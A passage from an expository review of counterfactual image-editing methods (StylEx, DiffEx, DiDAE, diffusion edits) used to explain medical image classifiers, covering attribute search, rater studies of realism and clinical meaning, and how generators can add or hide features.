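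Many methods mix attributes because they compute only one direction of change per classifier. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) describe this direction as the one that leads straight across the classifier's decision boundary. If the classifier responds to several features, an edit in this direction changes all of them. Their example is a classifier for blond hair, trained on photographs in which blond people are more likely to be female and to wear makeup. A single edit changed hair colour, apparent sex and makeup.

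*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx to find the separate attributes that affect a classifier and edit them one at a time. The later medical study by Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to photographs of the eye and to chest X-rays.

### StyleSpace

StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN whose generator assembles an image layer by layer. Each layer has many channels, which are maps of numbers that each add some visual detail. The generator starts from a vector $w$. At each layer, a linear formula turns $w$ into one style parameter per channel, which sets how strongly that channel acts. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, call the space of all these parameters StyleSpace. For images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, StyleSpace has 9,088 coordinates, compared with 512 for $w$.

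Changing one style parameter affects a single channel, while changing one number in $w$ affects whole layers, so a style parameter is more likely to alter only one thing in the picture. In a face generator, Wu and colleagues found separate style parameters for whether an ear is visible, its shape, and whether it has an earring.

They also measured how well the coordinates separate attributes. They generated 500,000 faces, used existing classifiers to label them for attributes such as grey hair and lipstick, and calculated two scores, each with a maximum of 1. *Disentanglement* is high if each coordinate controls at most one attribute, and *completeness* is high if each attribute depends on at most one coordinate. StyleSpace scored 0.75 for disentanglement and 0.87 for completeness, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 for the space of $w$. The separation is better in StyleSpace but still partial,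 even for faces. The test also needs a list of known attributes, so nobody could run it on retinal signs that have no name yet.

### Training the generator with the classifier

Wu and colleagues worked with generators that had already been through ordinary training. StylEx trains a new one for the classifier under study, together with an encoder $E$ that turns a real image into a vector $w$. From this vector and the classifier's output $f(x)$, the generator $G$ rebuilds the image:

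$$x' = G(E(x), f(x))$$

The classifier stays fixed, and training minimises four losses:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{cls}}$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual adversarial loss, which keeps the images realistic by training the generator against a discriminator. $L_{\text{reg}}$, a standard part of StyleGAN2, encourages steps of equal size in the latent space to change the image by similar amounts. The other two losses penalize differences between the rebuilt image and the original.

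The reconstruction loss has three parts:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x'-x\rVert_1 + \text{LPIPS}(x',x) + \lVert E(x')-E(x)\rVert_1$$

The first part adds up the differences between pixels. LPIPS compares the two images' activations inside another neural network, and this comparison matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. The last part requires the encoder to give both images nearly the same vector. Without $L_{\text{rec}}$, the generator could return a realistic image of a different person's retina.

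The classifier loss compares the classifier's output for the rebuilt image with its output for the original:

$$L_{\text{cls}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x')\,\|\,f(x)\big)$$

Progressive exaggeration uses the same kind of divergence, but to bring an edited image's score closer to a chosen target. During training, StylEx only has to produce copies that the classifier scores like the originals. It makes edits afterwards by changing the coordinates.

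The classifier loss penalizes copies that omit small details affecting the classifier's prediction. In a hypothetical example, a fundus photograph contains a few tiny yellow deposits, and the classifier gives it a 0.9 probability of diabetic macular edema (swelling at the centre of the retina). If the generator leaves out the deposits, the probability drops to 0.2. The reconstruction loss barely rises because the deposits cover few pixels, but the classifier loss is about 1.36, compared with 0.01 for a copy with a probability of 0.85.

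An ordinary StyleGAN has no such penalty. Its generator only needs to make images that pass for real photographs, and an image of a retina without deposits passes easily because many real retinas have none. If the generator never draws the deposits, no search will find a coordinate that controls them.

StylEx uses the classifier a second time by conditioning on its output, $f(x)$. It appends $f(x)$ to $w$ before applying the linear formulas that produce the style parameters, so every coordinate of StyleSpace depends partly on $f(x)$. This is meant to give StyleSpace more attributes that affect the classifier's decision.

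*Explaining in Style* compares generators trained with and without the classifier. The test edits up to ten of the top attributes in each of 1,000 images and counts how often the classifier's answer changes:

| Classifier | Answer changed, ordinary training | Answer changed, training with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
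| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Diabetic macular edema | 0.0% | 100% |

Using the classifier to train the generator made almost no difference for faces, probably because any good generator of faces has to draw glasses and wrinkles. But for retinas, the generator trained without the classifier produced only images that the classifier called healthy. The comparison removes both the conditioning and the classifier loss, so it cannot show how much each contributes. A success rate of 100 per cent also doesn't show that the ten attributes are separate from one another, because the test allows the program to change them all. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes was often not enough to change the classifier's answer, and it took 40 to do so in 94 per cent of the images.

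The medical version differs slightly. It weights the reconstruction and classifier losses at 0.1 each, and it is also trained to keep the classifier's internal activations similar for the original and the copy.

### Searching for attributes

Training produces thousands of coordinates without names, and most of them have nothing to do with the classifier's decision. In the medical study, StyleSpace had 5,952 coordinates because the images were smaller, at 512 by 512 pixels. The search for attributes goes as follows:

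1. Take 1,000 images, 500 from each class, and calculate the standard deviation of every coordinate across them.
2. Set aside the first 2,048 coordinates. They belong to the first two layers, where changes tended to be coarse and unrealistic.
3. For each image and each remaining coordinate, make one edit with the coordinate raised by four standard deviations and one with it lowered by four.
4. Run the classifier on both edits and record how far the predicted probability moves.
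5. For each coordinate and class, calculate the percentage of images whose probability moved by more than 0.15, and rank the coordinates by how often this happens.
6. Keep a coordinate if the percentage is above a cut-off in both classes, or above twice the cut-off in one of them. The cut-off was usually about 10 per cent.
7. Drop any coordinate whose effect has no consistent direction. If raising it makes one class more likely, lowering it should make the other class more likely.

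With 3,904 coordinates left after the second step, this amounts to about 7.8 million edited images for each classifier.

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier gives a fundus photograph a 0.40 probability of coming from a smoker, and the search tries three coordinates on it. The second column describes each coordinate for the reader, but the program uses only the coordinate's number.

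| Coordinate | Visible change | Probability when raised | Probability when lowered | Images moved by more than 0.15, in each class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,310 | Width of the veins | 0.62 | 0.21 | 31% | Kept |
| 3,075 | Colour of the optic disc | 0.44 | 0.37 | 2% | Too weak |
| 4,418 | Tint of the whole image | 0.65 | 0.61 | 38% | Dropped |

The third coordinate has the largest effect, but the classifier's probability for "smoker" rises whichever way the tint changes. Lang and colleagues use the direction test to remove edits like this because the effect often comes from images unlike anything in the training data, on which the classifier's output is unreliable. The test can also remove attributes that the classifier really uses. For example, a classifier for abnormal chest X-rays might respond to both unusually dark and unusually bright images, and the search would then discard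 brightness.

The second coordinate may also matter to the classifier, but less. The researchers used the same 0.15 threshold for every classifier but tuned the percentage cut-off by hand so that roughly ten attributes would remain. Between three and nine attributes passed for each of the eight medical tasks. These counts are a poor measure of how many features a classifier uses, because a lower cut-off would have kept more attributes.

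A shift of four standard deviations is large. If a coordinate follows a normal distribution, only about one image in 16,000 lies that far from the average in either direction. Such a large shift makes slight changes easier to see, but it also makes some images look less realistic.

The search can select an attribute whose edited images are not counterfactuals in the strict sense, because the edits don't change the classifier's decision. For example, an edit might raise a probability only from 0.10 to 0.30, which still shows what the classifier responds to.

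The original search in *Explaining in Style* works in rounds. It picks the coordinate with the largest average effect, removes the images that this coordinate alone can explain, and searches again among the rest, so later picks tend to cover images that earlier ones did not. The program can also rank the attributes for a single image, and that ranking may differ from the average one. In one photograph of a face, the five attributes that most influenced perceived age were not the ones that mattered most across the dataset.

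### Separating attributes with diffusion models

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that StylEx needs a lot of data and computation. Their datasets ranged from about 119,000 to 283,000 images, and training one generator took eight days on four of Google's TPUv3 chips. The method works well on images taken in a standard way, such as fundus photographs, but can work poorly when backgrounds, poses and distances vary widely, as in clinical photographs of skin.

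Diffusion models work better with varied scenes, and some methods reuse an existing one. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024) propose DiffEx in *Explaining in Diffusion*, a method that needs no new generator for each classifier. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, first lists attributes for the type of image, with subtypes such as "goatee" under "beard". A text-to-image diffusion model then adds each attribute to sample photographs, and the program ranks the attributes by the classifier's average score. To save time, it explores subtypes only under the highest-scoring attributes.

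DiffEx found ten attributes for retinal photographs, including macular holes and several kinds of haemorrhage, while *Explaining in Style* had found four. The counts are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different retinal classifiers, and because some of DiffEx's ten, such as glaucoma and cataract, are diseases rather than visual attributes.

A more basic limitation for discovering new signs is that DiffEx can test only the attributes on its list, whereas StylEx can show a change that nobody has words for. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that the list may miss important features in specialised fields. They also warn that the editing program may change other things along with the named attribute, which is a particular concern in medical images. When 50 people rated how well the edits isolated the intended attribute, the average was about 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and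 faces.

*DifCluE* (2025) looks for several directions without naming them. It uses a diffusion autoencoder, in which an encoder summarises an image as a vector and a diffusion model rebuilds the image from that vector. A clustering algorithm divides these vectors into groups, and editing an image towards different groups gives several counterfactuals for the same class.

DiDAE, the 2026 method of Bender and colleagues, comes closer to StylEx because it moves one coordinate at a time. An existing image model such as CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, turns the photograph into a vector $z$. A *dictionary* supplies directions $v_k$ in the space of these vectors, and each image has a coefficient $c_k$ for every direction. An edit changes one coefficient to a new value $c'_k$:

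$$z' = z + (c'_k - c_k)\,v_k$$

The new coefficient is the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images, so the step size depends on the data. This limits each coefficient but doesn't guarantee that the whole edited vector $z'$ is realistic. A diffusion model then turns $z'$ back into a picture, reusing noise recovered from the original photograph to preserve its pose, layout and texture.

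If people have labelled the images with attributes, the program can align the directions with the labels. Otherwise it can use the directions in which the images vary most, or directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns many directions but uses only a few for any one image. The directions of greatest variation are not always meaningful. In a test with synthetic images of squares, they separated the colour of the square from the colour of the background but mixed up horizontal and vertical position.

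DiDAE also checks its edits after drawing them. An edited picture counts as evidence that the classifier uses a direction only if it changes the real classifier's answer and, when the picture is encoded again, the intended coefficient has moved the right way. This check removed many false leads. For a classifier that tells fireboats from lifeboats, a direction that automatic labelling had named "hertfordshire" changed the answer of a simplified copy of the classifier in 309 images, but only four of the finished pictures passed. For the direction of a water jet, 92 out of 444 passed. The check cannot establish that a person would see one understandable change, and Bender and colleagues say their evaluation lacks a blinded study of what people see.

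Speed is DiDAE's clearest advantage. It produced about 14 face edits per second, while some gradient-based diffusion methods needed around 50 seconds per edit. But its diffusion model is trained without the classifier, so StylEx's problem with retinas could recur. If CLIP's vector doesn't encode a subtle sign, no direction in the dictionary can control it. The study didn't test DiDAE on retinas; its only medical images were microscope pictures of tissue.

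### When attributes do not come apart

When two properties always occur together in a dataset, an edit cannot both look realistic and change only one of them. Suppose that every wide vein is also dark. The discriminator would then reject a wide, pale vein as unrealistic, and training would not push the generator to learn separate controls for width and colour. Even if the classifier uses only the width, any realistic edit has to change both, and more searching will not find one that changes the width alone.

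A few exceptions in the data may be enough to separate two properties. In the face dataset that Bender and colleagues used, hair colour and sex went together in 98 per cent of the classifier's training images, but DiDAE could still change either one alone using a dictionary built from labelled attributes. In the tissue images, the presence of a tumour matched the hospital in every training image. DiDAE scored only 7.9 per cent there on a measure of how varied its edits of the same image were, compared with 71.8 per cent for faces. The two tests also used different kinds of dictionary and different image models, so the complete overlap may not fully explain the lower score.

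Editing one visual attribute doesn't show what caused it. In the medical study, StylEx found that wider retinal veins made the classifier more likely to predict that someone smoked. The panel of specialists noted that smoking, cardiovascular disease and diabetes are so closely linked that it would be hard to find a dataset of smokers without cardiovascular disease. An edit can therefore show that the classifier uses vein width without showing which of the three widened the veins.

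To check for known confounders such as age and sex, Lang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict these as well as the main condition, and gave the generator all the predictions. They could then measure whether an attribute that affected the main prediction also affected the others. Thicker eyeliner, for example, raised the predicted probability of being female as well as that of low haemoglobin. The technique reveals such links but doesn't remove them, and it works only for confounders that someone has thought to include.

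A property can also be spread over several coordinates. Wu and colleagues found that a few coordinates typically control each attribute of a face. Suppose widening the veins raises a probability by 0.30, and three coordinates each produce a third of the widening. If their effects add up, each coordinate raises the probability by only 0.10, and the search discards all three even though the classifier relies heavily on vein width.

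With stronger effects, the same property may instead appear several times among the results. Lang and colleagues found attributes that seemed to show a similar change in different places. Counting these as independent discoveries would exaggerate how much the classifier had learned. Bender and colleagues met the same problem when they tried to remove a misleading feature from a classifier by deleting its direction from the image model's vectors. This worked much less well than retraining the classifier on counterfactual images, which they attribute to the image model storing the feature in several overlapping directions.

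Some effects are large only when attributes change together. *Explaining in Style* includes a photograph of a diseased leaf in which changing any one of three attributes had a small effect, but changing all three made the classifier classify it as healthy. StylEx finds such combinations by changing the most influential attribute first, then adding whichever attribute increases the effect most, until the classification changes.

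Kazimi and colleagues report similar cases with faces. Changing the lip colour or the eye makeup alone hardly affected the output of a perceived-age classifier, but changing both shifted it strongly towards younger. They describe this as an interaction between attributes, but a classifier that simply adds the two contributions can produce the same pattern, because equal changes in the logit, the raw score behind the probability, don't produce equal changes in the probability. For example, if an image has a probability of 0.02 and two attributes each raise the logit by 2, either one alone lifts the probability to about 0.13, which is less than the rise of 0.15 that the search requires, while both together lift it to about 0.53. The original StylEx search measures changes in logits for this kind of reason. The medical version uses probabilities, so it can miss attributes in images whose probability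 is already close to 0 or 1.

Bender and colleagues describe the reverse difficulty with edits meant to change the classifier's answer. If a classifier relies about equally on two features and an edit changes only one, the other still supports the original class, and whether the answer changes is close to chance. DiDAE can therefore adjust two directions in one step, lowering one and raising the other. The answer then changes more often, but the viewer again sees two changes at once.

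The search can miss true interactions between attributes. If a classifier predicts disease only when two signs are both present, adding just one to a healthy image does not change the prediction, but the search would still find both signs in diseased images, where removing either one does. The search is more likely to fail when one attribute reverses the effect of another. For example, wide veins might suggest disease in a pale retina and health in a dark one. Widening the veins would then raise the probability of disease for some people and lower it for others, and the direction test would probably drop the coordinate as inconsistent. Testing every pair of coordinates would catch such cases, but 3,904 coordinates form about 7.6 million pairs. Testing the four combinations of up and down for each pair on the same 1,000 images would take about 30 billion edits.

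## Whether the edited images look real and carry clinical meaning

An ophthalmologist can judge, without knowing anything about the classifier, whether an edited image could pass as a real photograph (realism) and whether it shows the intended condition (clinical meaningfulness). Researchers usually test realism by mixing edited images with real ones and asking people to pick out the edits. If people do no better than guessing, the edits count as realistic. Researchers can test clinical meaningfulness by having clinicians diagnose the edited images and comparing each diagnosis with the class the edit was meant to show.

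### One without the other

An edit that hardly changes the photograph can look real but have no clinical meaning. Ilanchezian and colleagues' failed edits include an image of a healthy eye that was edited towards diabetic retinopathy but shows no lesions.

Text-guided generators have the same problem. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used Nano Banana, a general-purpose image model, to generate ultrasound scans of the neck arteries for people with different body mass indexes. Experts rated the scans' plausibility at an average of 4.00 out of 5. But when asked which scan in a pair belonged to the heavier person, they were right in 18 of 50 pairs, wrong in 16 and unable to tell in 16. Experts may not be able to read body mass from real scans either, so this result may not be entirely due to the generator.

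In the same study, generated scans of narrowed arteries showed the opposite pattern. An expert who assigned them to one of four grades of severity was right 65.3 per cent of the time, so the scans contained some readable signs of narrowing. But they had the lowest plausibility score of any task, 3.47, because the anatomy, blood-flow colours and velocity readings did not fit together.

Menten, Holland and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning*, found a similar mismatch in eye scans. They trained a GAN to edit OCT scans so that an eye looked older, younger or like that of the opposite sex. Five ophthalmologists sorted 50 real and 50 edited scans with 76.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Two of them scored 98 and 94 per cent by looking at the areas in front of and behind the retina and noticing that vessel shadows and small abnormalities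 occurred mostly in real scans. But the retinal layers changed in thickness with age in the edited scans much as they do in real people, with slightly too small a change in two of the four layers measured.

Automated scores do not establish whether edited images look real or carry clinical meaning, so they cannot replace a clinician's judgment. The usual score for realism, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the features that a neural network extracts from sets of real and generated images. Schmidt, Berens and Müller (2026), in *Ordinal Diffusion Models for Color Fundus Images*, warn that a good score does not guarantee clinical correctness. They also ran a classifier on fundus images that their model had generated for each grade of retinopathy. Its agreement with the intended grades was 0.87, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 for its agreement with the labels on real photographs.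 They suggest that the generator may exaggerate the typical features of each grade, or that many of the real photographs may be mislabeled.

Greater realism can also make an image more misleading. In *Technically Plausible but Clinically Misleading?*, Maglalang Israel, Gedde and Fernandez-Quilez (2026) showed a radiologist pairs of synthetic prostate scans for 50 patients. In each pair, only one scan came from a model that knew the patient's age and the result of a blood test. The radiologist found that scan more plausible in 76 per cent of pairs, but also rated it as more likely to mislead in 36 per cent. Some of these scans contained distinct local features that suggested a more specific reading than an age and a blood test could justify. This is only a pilot result because a single radiologist rated the scans.

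### Picking the edit out of three photographs

Ilanchezian and colleagues tested whether their diffusion edits looked real by showing raters three fundus images at a time, two real and one edited. Raters had up to 20 seconds to say which one a program had generated. All three images belonged to the same class. An eye edited to show diabetic retinopathy, for example, appeared next to two real eyes with the disease, so raters could not identify the edit by the presence of lesions.

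Each rater did 80 trials, 40 with diffusion edits and 40 with sparse edits, which were made without a generator. Each set of 40 had 20 trials with healthy eyes and 20 with diseased ones.

The results cover six ophthalmologists and four researchers who apply AI to eye images, but the methods section lists seven ophthalmologists, with 2 to 14 years of experience. The statistical analysis covers 800 trials, which divide evenly among ten total raters but not eleven.

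The raters found the diffusion edits 36.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 31.7 to 41.1), where guessing would give 33.3 per cent. The sparse edits were much easier to find, and ophthalmologists found 90.4 per cent of them and AI researchers 80.6 per cent. These results also serve as a check on the raters, since people who were careless or had misunderstood the task would not have found so many.

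A simple model makes these percentages easier to compare. Suppose that a rater recognises a share $s$ of the edits and guesses on the rest. The expected score is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{3}$$

A score of 36.3 per cent corresponds to raters recognising about 4 per cent of the diffusion edits. These edits were therefore close to indistinguishable from real photographs, though the upper end of the interval corresponds to raters recognising about 12 per cent. Ophthalmologists recognised 86 per cent of the sparse edits.

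A test of realism needs to include real images for comparison. In Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026), *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, an experienced radiologist rated 70 edited and 30 real mammograms for realism on a scale of 1 to 5. The radiologist often gave the real ones only a 2 or a 3. Without those ratings, similar scores for the edited images would have looked like a failure of the generator.

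Edits towards health were easier to spot than edits towards disease. Ilanchezian and colleagues estimate that the odds of finding an edit were 1.82 times as high for healthy images as for diseased ones. But this estimate combines the sparse and diffusion trials, so the difference for diffusion edits alone may be larger or smaller. They suggest that the diffusion model smooths the image while removing lesions and sometimes leaves traces of them. This explanation fits the mammogram study, in which a diffusion model replaced lesions with healthy tissue and radiologists tended to give lower ratings when the lesion had been large.

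The group tested only successful edits. It started with 200 photographs and kept those that the classifier had labelled correctly, if the classifier also gave the edited version a probability above 0.5 for the target class. This left 73 of the 80 healthy or mildly affected eyes, but only 85 of the 120 with more advanced disease. The photographs were also only 224 by 224 pixels. Real photographs lose fine detail at this size too, and some faults that might be visible in a larger edit could disappear.

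Three of the raters, the ophthalmologist Laura Kühlewein and the AI researchers Philipp Berens and Lisa Koch, are also authors of the paper. Authors benefit from a low detection rate, but they also know the typical faults of their method, so it is hard to say which way their participation would shift the result.

### Why the OCT edits were easier to spot

The group repeated the test with OCT scans, using only diffusion edits. The 80 trials included 20 with normal scans and 20 for each of three conditions. In diabetic macular edema, fluid forms cavities in the retina. Drusen are deposits under the retina that push its lowest layer up into bumps. In choroidal neovascularization, abnormal vessels grow from the layer behind the retina and break through it.

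Ophthalmologists found the edited scans more often than chance in all four classes. They did best with diseased scans edited to look normal, finding 66.7 per cent, the rate expected if they recognised half and guessed on the rest. These edits filled the cavities with tissue of the right texture but did not return the retina to its normal thickness. In the edits towards drusen, the bumps formed waves that were too regular. Raters said afterwards that they had quickly noticed such regularities. Edits towards macular edema were the hardest for ophthalmologists to find. The AI researchers found fewer OCT edits overall, probably because they had less experience with these diseases.

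Ilanchezian and colleagues give two likely reasons for the difference between OCT scans and fundus photographs. The lesions of early retinopathy are small and local, so a fundus edit can leave most of the picture unchanged. The OCT dataset contains mostly advanced disease, so an edit between a normal and a badly damaged retina must change much of the scan. Another study also suggests that the amount of change matters more than the type of image. Bellemo, Kumar Das and colleagues (2024) used a GAN to make the layer behind the retina easier to see, without adding or removing disease, in *Optical coherence tomography choroidal enhancement using generative deep learning*. Three ophthalmologists judged whether scans were real or synthetic, and their majority verdict was right only 47.5 per cent of the time.

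Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the thickness may go uncorrected because the classifier learned to tell healthy from diseased scans by texture and ignores thickness, so its gradient would not push the edit to change it. If so, the fault that ophthalmologists noticed would accurately reflect what the classifier had learned, and a generator that corrected the fault would hide this. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) makes the similar point that a highly realistic image may obscure what the classifier's answer depends on.

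### Grading the edited eyes

To test whether the edits were clinically meaningful, the group asked five ophthalmologists to grade 40 fundus images as healthy or as showing referable diabetic retinopathy, which is serious enough to need a specialist. Twenty images were real photographs and 20 were diffusion edits, and each set had ten images of each class. The correct answer for an edit was the class it was meant to show. If the edits were not clinically meaningful, the ophthalmologists should do worse on them than on the real photographs.

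The ophthalmologists' gradings were correct 81 per cent of the time for real photographs and matched the target class 78 per cent of the time for edited ones. The 78 per cent match is good evidence that the edits added and removed recognisable signs. If the edits had changed nothing that a clinician notices, the ophthalmologists would have graded each eye as it was before editing and, at their usual accuracy, matched the target class only about one time in five.

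The study is much weaker evidence that edited eyes are as easy to grade as real ones. The group compared the two sets with an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference:

$$\frac{0.78/0.22}{0.81/0.19} \approx 0.83$$

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 1.65. If ophthalmologists are right about 81 per cent of real photographs, the interval is consistent with their being right about roughly 64 to 88 per cent of edited ones. The group found no statistically significant difference ($p = 0.6$), but a study this small could easily miss a large one. To establish equivalence, the researchers would have to decide in advance how big a difference matters and collect enough gradings to rule it out. The interval is probably also too narrow, because the analysis treats all 200 gradings as independent although five people graded the same 40 images.

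The 20 edits were chosen from those that more than five raters in the realism study had taken for real photographs and that the classifier had assigned to their target class. The 78 per cent therefore describes some of the method's best edits. A random sample might include eyes with leftover lesions, or with new lesions too faint to notice.

It is less clear how hard the real photographs were to grade. The group describes the real diseased eyes as mostly mild or moderate, although its classifier counts mild retinopathy as healthy. Borderline eyes are hard to grade, so including them lowers the score that the edits had to match. But three of the real photographs, and none of the edits, showed severe or proliferative disease, which is easier to recognise. The group argues that this made the edited set harder to grade.

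Kühlewein, one of the five graders, is also listed as a rater for the realism study. That study included all 20 of these edits, so she may have seen them before.

### Signs that clinicians already know

The ophthalmologists in the grading study already knew the signs of diabetic retinopathy, and nobody asked them what the classifier relies on. Their grades are evidence that the edits contain these signs, but not that the classifier uses them.

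Edits can also be clinically meaningful while showing only part of a disease. Advanced retinopathy can cause bleeding into the gel that fills the eye, and some photographs of advanced cases are cloudy. Neither feature appeared in the edits. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the classifier may not have used these features, since the training data contained few examples of them. An ophthalmologist who grades an edit as diseased because of a few small haemorrhages would have no reason to report that other signs are missing.

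A more detailed test is to check which clinical signs appear in the edited images. *CheXplaining in Style*, a study of edited chest X-rays, did this for three conditions. According to *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024), radiologists in that study first listed the main and secondary signs they use to diagnose each condition, then marked which of these were present in the edited X-rays. Such a test can show that edits consistently contain one sign and omit another, but it covers only signs that radiologists know.

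Some tasks have no known clinical signs. Ophthalmologists cannot tell a man's fundus photograph from a woman's, so they could not judge whether edits from one sex to the other were right. In these cases, where experts might learn the most from a classifier, researchers can test whether the edited images look real but not whether they are clinically meaningful.

### Whether it is still the same eye

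Raters in the realism test never saw an edit next to its original, because the two real photographs in each trial came from the edit's target class. An edit could therefore pass as real, and the ophthalmologists could grade it correctly, even if it no longer looked like the same person's eye. Ilanchezian and colleagues report that the vessels, macula and optic disc were largely preserved, but they did not test this with raters.

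In *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026) compared three methods that edit a scan according to a text description. They used OCT scans of people with age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. Four clinically trained readers each judged whether the two scans in a pair showed the same eye, for 240 pairs. Sixty pairs were real scans, which provided a baseline, and each method supplied another 60.

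All three methods produced high-quality images and were about equally successful at making the intended change. With two of them, readers recognised that both scans showed the same eye about as well as they did with real pairs. With the third, SDEdit, they more often thought the edited scan showed a different eye. SDEdit adds noise to the original scan and then removes it, using the new description as a guide. The Tübingen method is similar but also penalises distance from the original, so SDEdit's result may not apply to it. Vessels are also easier to follow in a fundus photograph than in an OCT scan.

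Posada and colleagues first chose the settings for this version of SDEdit based only on realism and editing success. When they also considered the eye's identity, they chose a weaker edit, which preserved identity better with little loss of realism or editing success. Without such a check, an expert comparing the original with the edit could mistake a difference between two people's eyes for something the classifier had learned.

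## How a generator can add, hide or blend features

Faithfulness can be stated as a comparison of two sets. Let $U$ be the set of features that the classifier uses to separate the two classes in a given image, and $C$ the set that the edit changes. A perfectly faithful edit has

$$C = U$$

The edit adds any feature that is in $C$ but not in $U$, and hides any feature that is in $U$ but not in $C$. An added feature may lead an expert to think the classifier uses a sign it ignores. Nobody knows $U$ for a classifier trained on real retinal images, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted a feature or knew what the generated image should look like.

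Researchers also use narrower definitions that a program can approximate. In their 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues require that the change be plausible in practice and that the classifier respond strongly to it. They treat completeness separately. Their 2026 paper on DiDAE sets three conditions. Bender and colleagues ask there that the edited image $\tilde x$ be realistic, that realistic images very close to it also get the new answer, and that the change follow the direction $w$ in which the classifier's output mainly varies:

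$$|\cos(x-\tilde{x},\,w)| \approx 1$$

The last condition conflicts with editing one attribute at a time. If a classifier gives equal weight to two independent features, an edit that changes both equally has a cosine of 1, but an edit that changes only one has a cosine of 0.71. The single-feature edit therefore counts as less faithful, even though it is easier to read.

### Added features

Sparse edits to retinal images drew vessel-like lines over lesions, and Ilanchezian and colleagues describe these lines as artifacts. An expert who took the lines for vessels would conclude that the classifier associates extra vessels with health. More likely, the classifier responds to the loss of the lesion and would give a similar score if plain background filled the gap. Comparing the original and edited images cannot show which explanation is right, because the lesion disappears and the line appears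 in the same place.

A generator can also add or remove signs of disease. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) converted brain MRI scans from one type, FLAIR, to another, T1-weighted. Both types show the same tissue with different contrast, so a tumour in the original should appear in the converted scan, and a healthy brain should still look healthy.

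One of their models was a CycleGAN, which learns the conversion without matched pairs of scans. Its discriminator compares converted scans with real T1 scans. If all the real ones come from healthy brains, a tumour gives a converted scan away, and the generator can lower its loss by erasing the tumour. If all the real ones contain tumours, it can lower its loss by drawing one. CycleGAN has a second loss that is meant to preserve the content of a scan $a$. With $G$ for the conversion and $H$ for the conversion back, it is

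$$\lVert H(G(a)) - a \rVert$$

This loss doesn't guarantee a correct conversion. The generator can produce a converted scan that shows no tumour but encodes the information needed to restore it. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of generated images in cancer research, describes a CycleGAN that learned to hide features in this way. The reconstruction loss of Singla and colleagues has a similar weakness.

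Cohen and colleagues started with 1,700 MRI slices, half of them with tumours, and set 300 aside for testing. They trained three types of model to convert scans, each with 11 proportions of tumours in the target scans, from 0 to 100 per cent. They used a separate classifier, which was 80 per cent accurate, in place of a doctor. With CycleGAN, this classifier found tumours in more of the converted test scans as the proportion of tumours in the target scans rose, even though the test scans were the same each time. The classifier's labels varied less with a conditional GAN trained on matched pairs, but that model's pixel errors still varied with the proportion of tumours. A network trained only to match pixels was affected least and failed mainly when its training scans contained no tumours.

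In some brains that the classifier labelled correctly after every conversion, the tumour shrank or grew depending on the mix of training images, so a correct label did not guarantee an accurate image. Cohen and colleagues advise against letting doctors interpret converted images without tools to verify the conversion.

They call their demonstration a caricature, and their generators were not meant to explain a classifier, but researchers still build counterfactual methods on the same kind of loss. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (Murtaza, 2026) uses a cycle-consistent GAN on tuberculosis and brain tumour images. It takes the difference between the original and generated images as the explanation, so anything the generator adds becomes part of the explanation. Murtaza warns that earlier generative methods constrained the change too loosely, which could produce irrelevant differences.

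Diffusion models also learn what is common in their training set, even though they have no discriminator. The Tübingen group gave diseased eyes extra weight in training, which could in principle bias every edit towards disease. However, the lesions were faint in edits guided by an ordinary classifier, which suggests that this did not happen.

### Hidden features

A generator cannot show a feature it never learned to produce. In an extreme case, the StyleGAN produced only healthy-looking retinas until researchers trained it together with the classifier. Partial gaps are harder to notice. Some real photographs of advanced retinopathy contain scars from laser treatment, but images edited towards the advanced grades mostly lacked them. The diffusion model may have been trained on too few scars to produce them, or the classifier may not use them, and the edited images would look the same in either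 case. The difference would matter in an audit, because a classifier that uses laser scars could be recognising treated eyes instead of damaged ones.

A feature can also be missing because people cannot see it. Bender and colleagues note that passing the classifier's gradient back through a diffusion model's denoising steps suppresses the part that does not lead towards realistic images. This is meant to protect against adversarial examples. But if two clinics use cameras with slightly different sensor noise, and one clinic sees most of the diseased patients, a classifier could learn to rely on the noise. The denoising steps might then filter out the noise, and the edit would show only haemorrhages.

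In the same paper, the group tested whether edits reveal a feature they knew the classifier relied on. They made images of a square on a plain background and trained a classifier to judge the square's brightness. The background's brightness was correlated with the label, and the background covered more pixels than the square, so the classifier came to rely on the background. They then measured how often each method's successful edits changed the background, as a percentage of how often the background was the dominant feature.

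DiME, an existing diffusion method, changed the classifier's answer for 31.9 per cent of the images but scored 0 on this measure. Its edits changed the answer without changing the background, so anyone studying them would have missed what the classifier mainly relied on. Two other existing methods, FastDiME and ACE, scored 7 and 37 per cent, although ACE rarely changed the answer. The group's own method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), scored 104 per cent, so its edits changed the background slightly more often than they should have.

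### Blended features

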